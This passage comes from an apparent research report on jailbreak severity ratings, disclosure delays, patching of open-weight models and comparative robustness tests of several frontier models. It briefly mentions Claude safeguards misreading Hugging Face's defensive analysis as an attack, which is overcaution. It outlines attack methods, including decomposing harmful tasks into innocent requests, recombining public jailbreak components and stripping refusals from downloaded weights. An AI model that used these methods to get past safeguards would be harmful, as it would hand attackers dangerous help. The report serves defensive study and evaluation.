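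| Breadth | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic's scale for jailbreak severity has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however widely it has spread.

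Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have received a more severe rating because it gave attackers a new capability. If the same jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, it would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and attackers would gain no new capability.

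Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two more of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless example of a common database attack of the kind found in tutorials.

The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides would still have needed to agree on what to test, such as the known flaws in Amazon's report or harder ones that weaker models could not find. The jailbreak added no capability and belonged at CJS-0 if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in the report, but it belonged higher if officials were right that it gave attackers useful help.

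A jailbreak gets a lower discoverability score if the researcher who finds it keeps it confidential than if they post it online. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if developers respond to the highest scores first, they will give less priority to researchers who follow coordinated disclosure. Anthropic can correct for this by using its discretion to raise a jailbreak's level, for example when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another.

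Anthropic promises immediate mitigation only for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and only once it has confirmed the severity. Its post on Fable 5's return sets no deadline for less severe jailbreaks.

### Reporting and round-the-clock monitoring

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. It said it was also creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours.

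Continuous monitoring could shorten the time to acknowledge a report, especially one that arrives at night or on a weekend. It might also have helped the cipher researchers, whose first emails to Anthropic got no meaningful reply. But the team monitors only the "key" channels, and a developer can acknowledge a report quickly and still take a long time to fix the jailbreak.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, though without a specific deadline, and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. In June the government had learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. Under the new arrangement, it should also hear from Anthropic.

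Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could find attacks that nobody reports. It said the rule hurt its relations with customers but let it investigate and stop jailbreaks. It later relaxed the rule, allowing eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until it introduces a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls. Until then, Anthropic will have less material to review if an attack comes from one of those customers' accounts.

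### Tests of Fable 5.1

On 1 September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of that model, of Fable 5 or of Opus 5. Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyber misuse:

| Tester | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
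| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, with 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits, and useful answers to 2 of the 200 questions |

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's rules permitted the behaviour in one. In the other ten, the testers split a harmful task into requests that each looked innocent. Four of these ended in a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. A classifier for Fable 5.1 can't easily stop this method, because Anthropic means to allow each of the individual requests.

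These tests are more informative than the over-99% figure from June because the attackers could try many approaches. Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which could make 400 calls to the model and go back and try again when the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, even though it blocked much less defensive work. That suggests Anthropic reduced false positives without making the model much easier to misuse, at least for this attacker.

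The claim covers only critical jailbreaks, which Anthropic describes as universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that a specialist took months to find and then kept secret might therefore not count as critical, even if it unlocked just as much.

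## What can smaller developers and publishers of open weights do?

Anthropic could move staff from other teams to work on Fable 5's safeguards, but smaller developers don't have staff to spare. Those that run their own service can still borrow much of what they need to respond to a new attack. Publishers of open weights have a harder problem, because they can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

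### What a small team needs

| Need | What it is for | What a small company can borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Reading reports, judging severity, approving a fix | Advice, but someone in the company still has to decide |
| Logs | Finding out who used the attack and what they got | Tools for storage and search, but not the records themselves |
| Labelled data | Teaching a classifier what to block and what to allow | Public test sets, and variants that a language model writes |
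| Computing | Training a classifier and running it on each request | A guard model that someone else has trained, or a cloud host's filter |

Computing power is probably the easiest of these to get. Retraining an open guard model, as Peng and colleagues did in the Rapid Response experiment, takes little of it by the standards of AI training. Running the guard on every request takes more over time.

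Staff time is harder to find. Suppose a service handles 200,000 requests a day and its classifier flags 0.5% of them. Reviewing all 1,000 flags at two minutes each would take 33 hours of work a day, or about four full-time people. A small company would have to review a sample or let a language model sort the flags first, and would miss some attacks either way.

Expert help mostly goes to the biggest companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) says his team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has worked with most frontier developers and helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix several attacks.

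Smaller developers can use shared tests, which are open to everyone. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new set of adversarial attacks. The index also checks whether models still answer harmless requests, so a company could use it to see whether a fix blocks too much. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan is releasing 12 more benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards made up entirely of defences that other developers already run, which a small company can use as a checklist.

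Older tests are less useful because a model can pass them and still fail against a new attack. When the cloud host Ubicloud compared four models, three refused 96–99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a well-known public set, and resisted all the stored jailbreaks in another set.

### Do borrowed guards stop new attacks?

Borrowed guard models stop some attacks. The retrained guard in the Rapid Response experiment blocked most altered versions of the attacks it was trained on. But long prompts got past the lightweight filters that Jaiswal and colleagues tested, and the October 2026 study of safety classifiers found a way to make the classifiers judge the wrong text. A borrowed guard is therefore a good start, but someone has to keep updating it.

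A company that runs an open guard on its own servers can retrain it itself, while one that relies on a cloud host's filter has to wait for the host to update it. But attackers can also download an open guard and test attacks on it in private, and an attack that gets past a popular guard may work on every service that uses it.

Even an imperfect guard is probably better than none. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for the technology company Cisco. On average, attacks in a single message succeeded 13% of the time, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 64% of the time. A service built on one of these models without added protection has the same weakness. Cisco sells AI security products, and another AI model judged the answers, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. But attacks spread over a conversation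 succeeded more often than single-message attacks against all eight models.

Developers also need someone to read incoming reports. The security company Mindgard found a jailbreak of two Kimi models and emailed their Beijing-based developer, Moonshot AI, on 27 July 2026. It wrote again about a week later and published on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Moonshot replied to Mindgard only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, which relays a BBC report. Moonshot told the BBC that it valued outside contributions and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, and it did not show that the model's dangerous answers would work in practice.

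A slow reply doesn't always mean a company is short of money. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the company's market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. Some smaller developers do fix flaws, as Mistral did with Whisper Leak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources developers put into them, and finds little connection with the model's capability.

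### One attack, many copies

On 9 November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, reported that Moonshot's newest model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, but with up to 99.4% under one simple attack. Moonshot had published the model's weights about five days earlier. How far a fix could spread depends on who runs each copy:

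| Copy | Who can fix it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot | It adds a filter or replaces the model, and all users get the fix |
| Copies on other companies' servers | Each host | The host hears of the attack, then adds a filter or adopts a new version |
| Copies that people run themselves | Each user | The user hears of the attack and chooses to update |
| Altered copies | Whoever altered them | They add a filter, or repeat their changes on the new version |
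| Copies in an attacker's hands | Nobody | The attacker keeps the old version |

Hosts matter a great deal for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because most people will use a copy on someone else's servers. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its size as about 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Hosted copies of an older model, DeepSeek V3.1, received 97.5 million queries in four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

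Moonshot has some influence over the larger hosts. Under its licence, a company that offers the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Moonshot could use these agreements to warn hosts of new attacks or require them to install fixes, but it is unclear whether it does.

Fixes are harder to deliver to altered copies of a model. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Cursor built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. If the original publisher released a corrected version, Cursor's users would benefit only after Cursor repeated its changes on that version. Cursor has dismissed a report about its outdated copy of Chromium as out of scope.

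A publisher also can't warn users it doesn't know about. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track.

A weighted-exposure calculation shows how much the slowest copies matter. Suppose the developer's own service handles 50% of all use, other hosts handle 30%, and people run the remaining 20% themselves. The developer blocks an attack on day 5 and the hosts block it on day 30, but the private copies never change. Over 90 days the exposure is:

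0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 29.5 days

The private copies account for 18 of those days, and that number grows by one every five days. The average understates the danger because an attacker can choose an unprotected copy and use it on all 90 days.

Attackers who have the weights may not need a jailbreak. UK AISI says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and anyone who runs the model can switch off the separate classifiers around it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). That is true for someone who wants to misuse their own copy, but the safeguards still matter when a company runs the model as a public service, because its users can't alter the weights.

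### How GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did in government tests

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is its latest test of an open-weight model to include jailbreak results. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without extra filters, as a user might. It ran Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek V4 model in the same way for comparison. It also compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, which had all their public safeguards switched on.

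| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, first alone and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak |
| Sensitive biology questions | Alone and with public jailbreaks | Answered more often than the US models, less often than the other Chinese ones |
| Writing exploits | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
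| Hijacking an agent with public attacks | Best of 31 attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents | No successful attacks |
| Hijacking an agent with tailored attacks | An automated attacker searched for weaknesses in each model | Resisted for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the US ones |

The public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. This is encouraging, but because they are public, Z.ai could have trained the model on them. The security company F5 got a less favorable result in July, scoring GLM-5.2 at 46.58 for resistance to common injections and jailbreaks, compared with 81.13 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5 sells security products and used a different set of attacks, so neither result disproves the other. A model's ranking depends on which attacks the testers try.

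GLM-5.2's most serious weaknesses in CAISI's tests appeared without a jailbreak. It refused cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose but worked on exploits when the request didn't mention one, so blocking a new jailbreak wouldn't fix this.

The comparison with the US models is a fair test of what people can use, but it doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the classifiers around them. A host that put a good classifier in front of GLM-5.2 might close part of the gap. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

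The newer *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

Earlier CAISI tests are now mostly of historical interest. They include a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST said lagged behind US models in security, and a November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The politics around these tests are a reason for some caution. When the government announced the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates", and The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. However, the GLM-5.2 assessment is more credible because several of its results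 favour a Chinese company.

### Are open-weight models 15 times easier to break?

According to the written summary of Davies' talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies didn't give that number in the talk, but he said there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers can manipulate the weights directly.

The "15 times easier" figure probably comes from the same data as a chart in UK AISI's trends report, which compares how long experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak for different models. Davies mentioned closed models that took about five hours. If the comparison was with one of those, the open-weight model would have taken about 20 minutes.

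The gaps between closed models were similar or larger. Davies said some companies' latest models took 30 minutes to break and others took five hours, a tenfold difference. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but ten minutes on other harmful topics, a thirtyfold difference. UK AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to break as closed models from less careful providers.

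Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric", and the comparison appears to rest on a handful of models from 2025. The comparison is reasonable evidence that open-weight models were much easier to break than the best-defended closed ones, but it isn't a good estimate of attack time for open-weight models in general. It also doesn't measure how long a fix takes.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

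Since publishers can't fix the copies that people already have, they have to do most of their safety work before release. They can, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have, and this protection comes with every copy, including altered ones.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data from the model's training but keeping general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still solved about four in five problems and did better than its predecessor. No independent tester has verified these results.

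The filtering didn't make the model more likely to refuse. Struppek and colleagues' attack got harmful help in every area they tested, including cyber attacks. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on cyber material, or include that material in a request. In 2025, UK AISI saw early evidence that filtering can remove harmful abilities and leave useful ones intact, but considered it unclear how precise or effective the technique is in practice.

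Filtering also makes models less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to stop them. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software. A model with less information about vulnerabilities will be worse at that.

### Training that resists tampering

A developer can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. During training, it imitates an attacker who retrains the model on harmful examples, and rewards the model for still refusing harmful requests afterwards. But a real attacker may still remove the safeguards by using a different method or retraining the model for longer than the developer did.

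There is little evidence that this works well yet. UK AISI reports limited progress in defending open-weight models, even in exploratory academic research. Chang and colleagues looked at what developers had published about preventing malicious retraining, which can be set beside the results of their own attacks:

| Model | Single-message attacks | Attacks over a conversation | Did the developer report steps against malicious retraining? |
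|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 (1B) | 15.3% | 25.9% | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | Yes |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | Reported safety tests |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | Yes |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | No |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | No |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | No |

Of the four developers that reported such steps, all but Meta also did relatively well against conversational attacks. But these attacks only used prompts, so the results can't show whether the models would keep their safeguards if someone retrained them. The results may just reflect how much each company cared about safety in general.

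### Testing altered copies before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a publisher can test what an attacker could do with them. It removes the safeguards from its own copy, perhaps retrains it on dangerous material, and measures what the altered model can do. If the result is too dangerous, the publisher can still filter the training data more strictly or keep the weights private, which it can't do after release.

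CAISI measured how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. It did not test altered copies of the model, so it treats its results as a lower bound. A publisher that tests only how often its model refuses will also underestimate how easily the model can be misused.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. If someone finds a serious weakness in between, the developer can still fix it in the version people will download.

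Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so even government testers could report before the weights were due. Their finding that the safeguards allowed offensive cyber work doesn't seem to have changed the plan, because K3 was available as an open-weight model by October. Mindgard's email about its jailbreak arrived on 27 July, probably too late to affect the weights.

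The interval for K3.1 Pro was about 12 days, from 23 October to 4 November, and Struppek and colleagues published their attack five days after it ended. Even if they had reported it on the first day, the developer would have had only about 12 days to respond, while the fastest exactly dated fix in the joint disclosures, Anthropic's partial one for its coding agent, took 39 days. A staged release gives real protection only if the developer invites people to attack the model during the interval and is willing to postpone releasing the weights when they succeed.

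### The case for open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights. According to CBS News, they accepted that the risks were "real and distinct" but argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Several signatories publish open weights or sell the hardware to run them, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

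Their argument has some support. Peng and colleagues used an open guard and two open models in the Rapid Response experiment, and anyone can repeat or improve on that work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude models, but the models' safeguards misclassified its analysis as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

Users of open weights also don't depend on the developer staying in business or keeping the service running. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI lists this as a benefit, along with privacy, lower costs and freedom to customise. UK AISI also calls open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model for 19 days, whereas nobody could have cut off people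 running their own copy of Kimi.

Users' freedom to add defences to an open-weight model helps most against prompt injection. A company that runs the model as an assistant is a potential victim, so it has a strong reason to install a guard or retrain the model as soon as it hears of a new attack, and it can do so before the publisher responds. With a jailbreak, the person who controls the copy may be the attacker, who can ignore any defences the publisher releases.

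## Are safety levels drifting apart?

Open-weight models are hard to patch, so they could easily fall behind. But hosted models from large, rich companies also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. These differences are easy to show, but it is much harder to show that they are growing.

"Drifting apart" can mean that the gap between the best and worst protected models widens, that the spread across all developers grows even if those two extremes stay the same, or that the same companies stay behind year after year while everyone improves. A single test can only reveal a gap. Finding a trend requires running the same test on successive models from the same companies, which few people have done.

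The answer also depends on how safety is measured. Suppose one company goes from blocking 98% of attacks to blocking 99.8%, while a rival goes from 80% to 90%. The gap between their block rates shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9.8, but the gap in how many tries an attacker needs grows, because that number rises tenfold for the first company and only doubles for the rival. Block rates tend to converge once the leaders approach 100%, while the time or money an attack takes has no upper limit and can keep diverging.

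### Forty times harder to break

In its December 2025 trends report, UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts got past the first model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second model took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. It attributed the increase to extra layers of safeguards at several companies and to more work on finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

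The institute doesn't name the companies, so it's unclear whether the 40-fold rise measures one developer's improvement. If the two models came from different developers, part of the rise may be a gap that already existed between them.

The result still suggests how safety levels may have diverged. A model that falls to a known attack in ten minutes has almost no protection, so if that was typical of leading models at the time, no company could have been far behind the others. By late 2025, Davies described a tenfold difference between companies' latest models. That would mean the gap opened within about a year, because some companies improved and others didn't.

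UK AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how often they withstood attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies described the trend as positive but not very dramatic.

Robustness is only weakly linked to capability, which suggests that companies that lag behind have to work on safeguards directly and can't catch up just by releasing smarter models. A smarter model may even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

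The institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 took slightly less time than the seven hours, but the two times aren't comparable because the institute also had an automated method of attack by then. The shorter time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards had stopped improving.

### The price of breaking four leading models

The most detailed comparison of large developers comes from FAR.AI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested each model in four steps:

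1. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These included ways to frame a request, disguise its wording or follow up on an answer.
2. They combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.
3. They tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Attacks that worked on at least half the requests in an area moved on to a set of 24.
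4. Attacks that again worked on at least half faced all 72 requests in that area. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

By this definition, a jailbreak that works only for cyber attacks can still be universal. The results for the newest models, which FAR.AI tested in mid-July 2026 (Gemini two weeks earlier), were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
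|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random search, but more effectively. The success rates of the two approaches had a correlation of 0.93 across the two vulnerable models and five areas.

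The dollar figures need more caution than the counts. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and tries attacks at random. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the figure estimates the least an attacker would probably spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Grok's measured rate of 6.3% is 21 times that, but the gap in dollars is more than 240-fold, so much of it probably comes from other parts of the calculation, such as the price of each query. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking.

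The $14,000 figure doesn't show what it would cost to break Claude or GPT, because the attacks were all fixed in advance, whereas a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but UK testers had broken the same model in under six hours, which would probably cost far less than $14,000 in expert time.

AI judges scored the answers. When checked against human labels on 600 answers, they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. In biology they missed about a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judges probably missed borderline answers more often, but a count of zero in biology is still weaker evidence than a count of zero elsewhere.

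That matters for Grok 4.5, because the expert found no universal biological jailbreak for it. In the full report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a broader claim than the report supports, describing a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area tested.

The leaderboard has other limits. FAR.AI tested models through direct chat, not as agents, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. It also scored only harmful requests, so a company could improve its result by blocking more requests overall, including harmless ones. Anthropic, for example, accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5.

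FAR.AI shared an unredacted version of the report with frontier companies before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The published report includes no replies from them. FAR.AI promised to update the ranking as new models came out, but newer versions of Grok and Gemini have come out since the July figures.

### The same test on older and newer models

*aiXamine* (2026) includes one of the few tests that cover two generations of models from several companies. It scores resistance to three kinds of jailbreak from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. In the first kind, an attacking model revises its prompt in response to the target's answers. The second uses known jailbreaks, and the third uses requests written in cipher.

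| Model | Adaptive attack | Known jailbreaks | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 41 | 99.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| **Gap between best and worst** | **41** | **30.7** | **8.8** |
| Claude 4.5 | 96 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| **Gap between best and worst** | **58** | **0.7** | **3.1** |

Protection against known jailbreaks and ciphers is now almost the same across the three companies. All three improved against the adaptive attack, but the gap between Claude and Grok grew from 41 points to 58. Grok 4.1 was about as resistant to the attack as Claude 3.5 had been a generation earlier. If the scores represent the share of attacks that failed, the adaptive attack was 1.7 times as likely to succeed against Grok 3 as against Claude 3.5, and more than 15 times as likely against Grok 4.1 as against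 Claude 4.5.

This is the clearest evidence of divergence, but it covers only three companies and two models from each, all now old. Google has only one score, a 20 for Gemini 3 on the adaptive attack. Two open-weight Qwen models scored 98 and 99, above Claude, although Cisco had easily broken an older Qwen model in long conversations. A high score on one automated attack may not carry over to others.

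Grok 4.1 stopped nearly all the known jailbreaks in the older test, but fixed attacks built from public techniques worked very well on Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's newer test. This is probably because Timm and colleagues rewrote and recombined the techniques, expecting companies to have patched prompts already in circulation. A company that blocks particular prompts instead of the whole class of attacks would do well on the older test and badly on the newer one.

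*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compared models on the same test, running 11 published attack methods with 60 harmful questions on eight GPT models and four of Meta's Llama models. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete and addressed the original question. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within each family. This fits the convergence on known attacks, since developers have had time to train against published methods. The test covered only two model families and no new attacks, so it can't show how far apart safety levels are across the industry.

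Success rates from different papers can't be reliably combined to show a trend, because the papers judge answers differently. Huang and colleagues tested several judging methods that other researchers had used on the same 330 answers. Measured against human labels, the methods' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%, while JailMeter reached 97%. A model could therefore seem to improve just because a new paper used a stricter judge.

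FAR.AI also tested two generations of some models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. The expert's attacks produced 10 biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as its predecessor or more. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed ahead, but the test can't show whether their lead grew because they scored zero in both generations.

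The order was similar a year earlier, judging by what companies disclosed. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reviewed the companies' published safeguards against biological misuse. He found decent evidence of robustness from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, and almost no information from Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI said it had deployed filters but did not describe them. A company can have good safeguards and say little about them, so this comparison measures openness as much as protection. The Future of Life Institute's index has the same weakness as a measure of drift, because it grades practices and disclosures. A company could improve its grade by publishing a policy without making its models harder to break.

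### Does the same company always come last?

Companies rank differently depending on the kind of attack. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on FAR.AI's jailbreaks, but Gemini 4 did best against prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker that December. According to iAfrica, attackers with up to 15 tries compromised Gemini 4's two versions 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The attackers compromised an open-weight model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

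Gemini 4 is also newer than the model FAR.AI tested, so Google may have improved its defences against jailbreaks too. Without a test of both kinds of attack on the same version, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the attack and how much from the model.

Grok's position also varies. On F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranks third with 93.31 points, behind two Claude models. This could mean that SpaceXAI has improved its safeguards since Grok 4.5, or that Grok resists F5's attacks better than other attacks. F5's scores also change for reasons that are hard to trace. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rose from 93.08 points in July to 98.

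Vendors change their tests to keep up with new attacks, which makes the tests more useful to buyers but makes trends harder to measure. When CalypsoAI, the security company that created the index F5 now publishes, added new attacks one month, average scores fell by 12.5%, but the models hadn't necessarily become weaker.

0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* show how unstable such lists can be. In July 2026, two Meta models headed its list of the five most jailbroken model families, with GPT third and Grok fourth. By September, Grok was first, GPT was fifth, and the Meta models had dropped off the list. Each list covers the previous six months, so the two periods overlapped by about four months. Such a large change is probably due more to which models and exploits 0DIN tested than to any sudden improvement at Meta.

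Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) found that every closed model it tested, even the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, failed against some attacks spread over a conversation. Attacks succeeded least often, 7.89% of the time, against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which rarely features in comparisons of leading models. Like F5 and CalypsoAI, Cisco benefits when buyers believe that models need extra protection.

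### Why do rich companies score badly?

Money alone doesn't explain the differences. A small company may be unable to pay for good safeguards, but the two developers whose safeguards FAR.AI broke were Google, one of the richest companies in the world, and SpaceXAI, which can afford to train frontier models.

To explain the differences in safety, UK AISI points to how much effort companies make and which models they choose to protect with their best safeguards. This is plausible, but the reasoning is circular if the only evidence of effort is a good test result. The trends report gives no spending figures that would settle the matter.

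Some independent evidence comes from Timm and colleagues, who point out that Anthropic began using its Constitutional Classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed several layers of defences that July. Both companies therefore had at least a year to improve their defences before the leaderboard tests. Google DeepMind was also using classifiers by August 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, but Gemini still did badly. Using a classifier is evidently not enough, and a company also has to keep attacking and retraining it.

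A company's choice of which attacks to defend against may matter more than its total effort. Google's published work on Gemini focused on hidden instructions that make the model leak a user's data, and its bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. Gemini's good results on prompt injection and poor results on jailbreaks fit those priorities. The priorities also make commercial sense, since a company whose assistant reads people's email has to protect its own customers first. UK testers saw the same selectivity within a single model, which resisted attacks far longer on biology than on other topics.

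Some companies also want their models to refuse less. Rzeczpospolita's *Elon Musk stworzył antysemicką AI?* (2026) notes that Musk promoted Grok as "anti-woke" and that its developer deliberately made it less politically correct. The article also reports how six models handled antisemitic, anti-Zionist and extremist material in a test by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism. Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok 21. DeepSeek came third, ahead of Google and Meta, which again suggests that a developer's wealth isn't decisive. The ADL, with which Musk has publicly feuded, judged what counts as harmful, so the scores reflect a disagreement about values as well as the quality of safeguards.

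The flood of sexualised images that Grok made of real people around the start of 2026 is a clearer case. Users could simply ask for the images without any new attack, so a faster response to jailbreaks would not have prevented them. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an analysis that found Grok was making about 6,700 of them an hour at one point. Salvaggio argues that the flood resulted from design decisions, including the decision to let Grok post its images directly on X.

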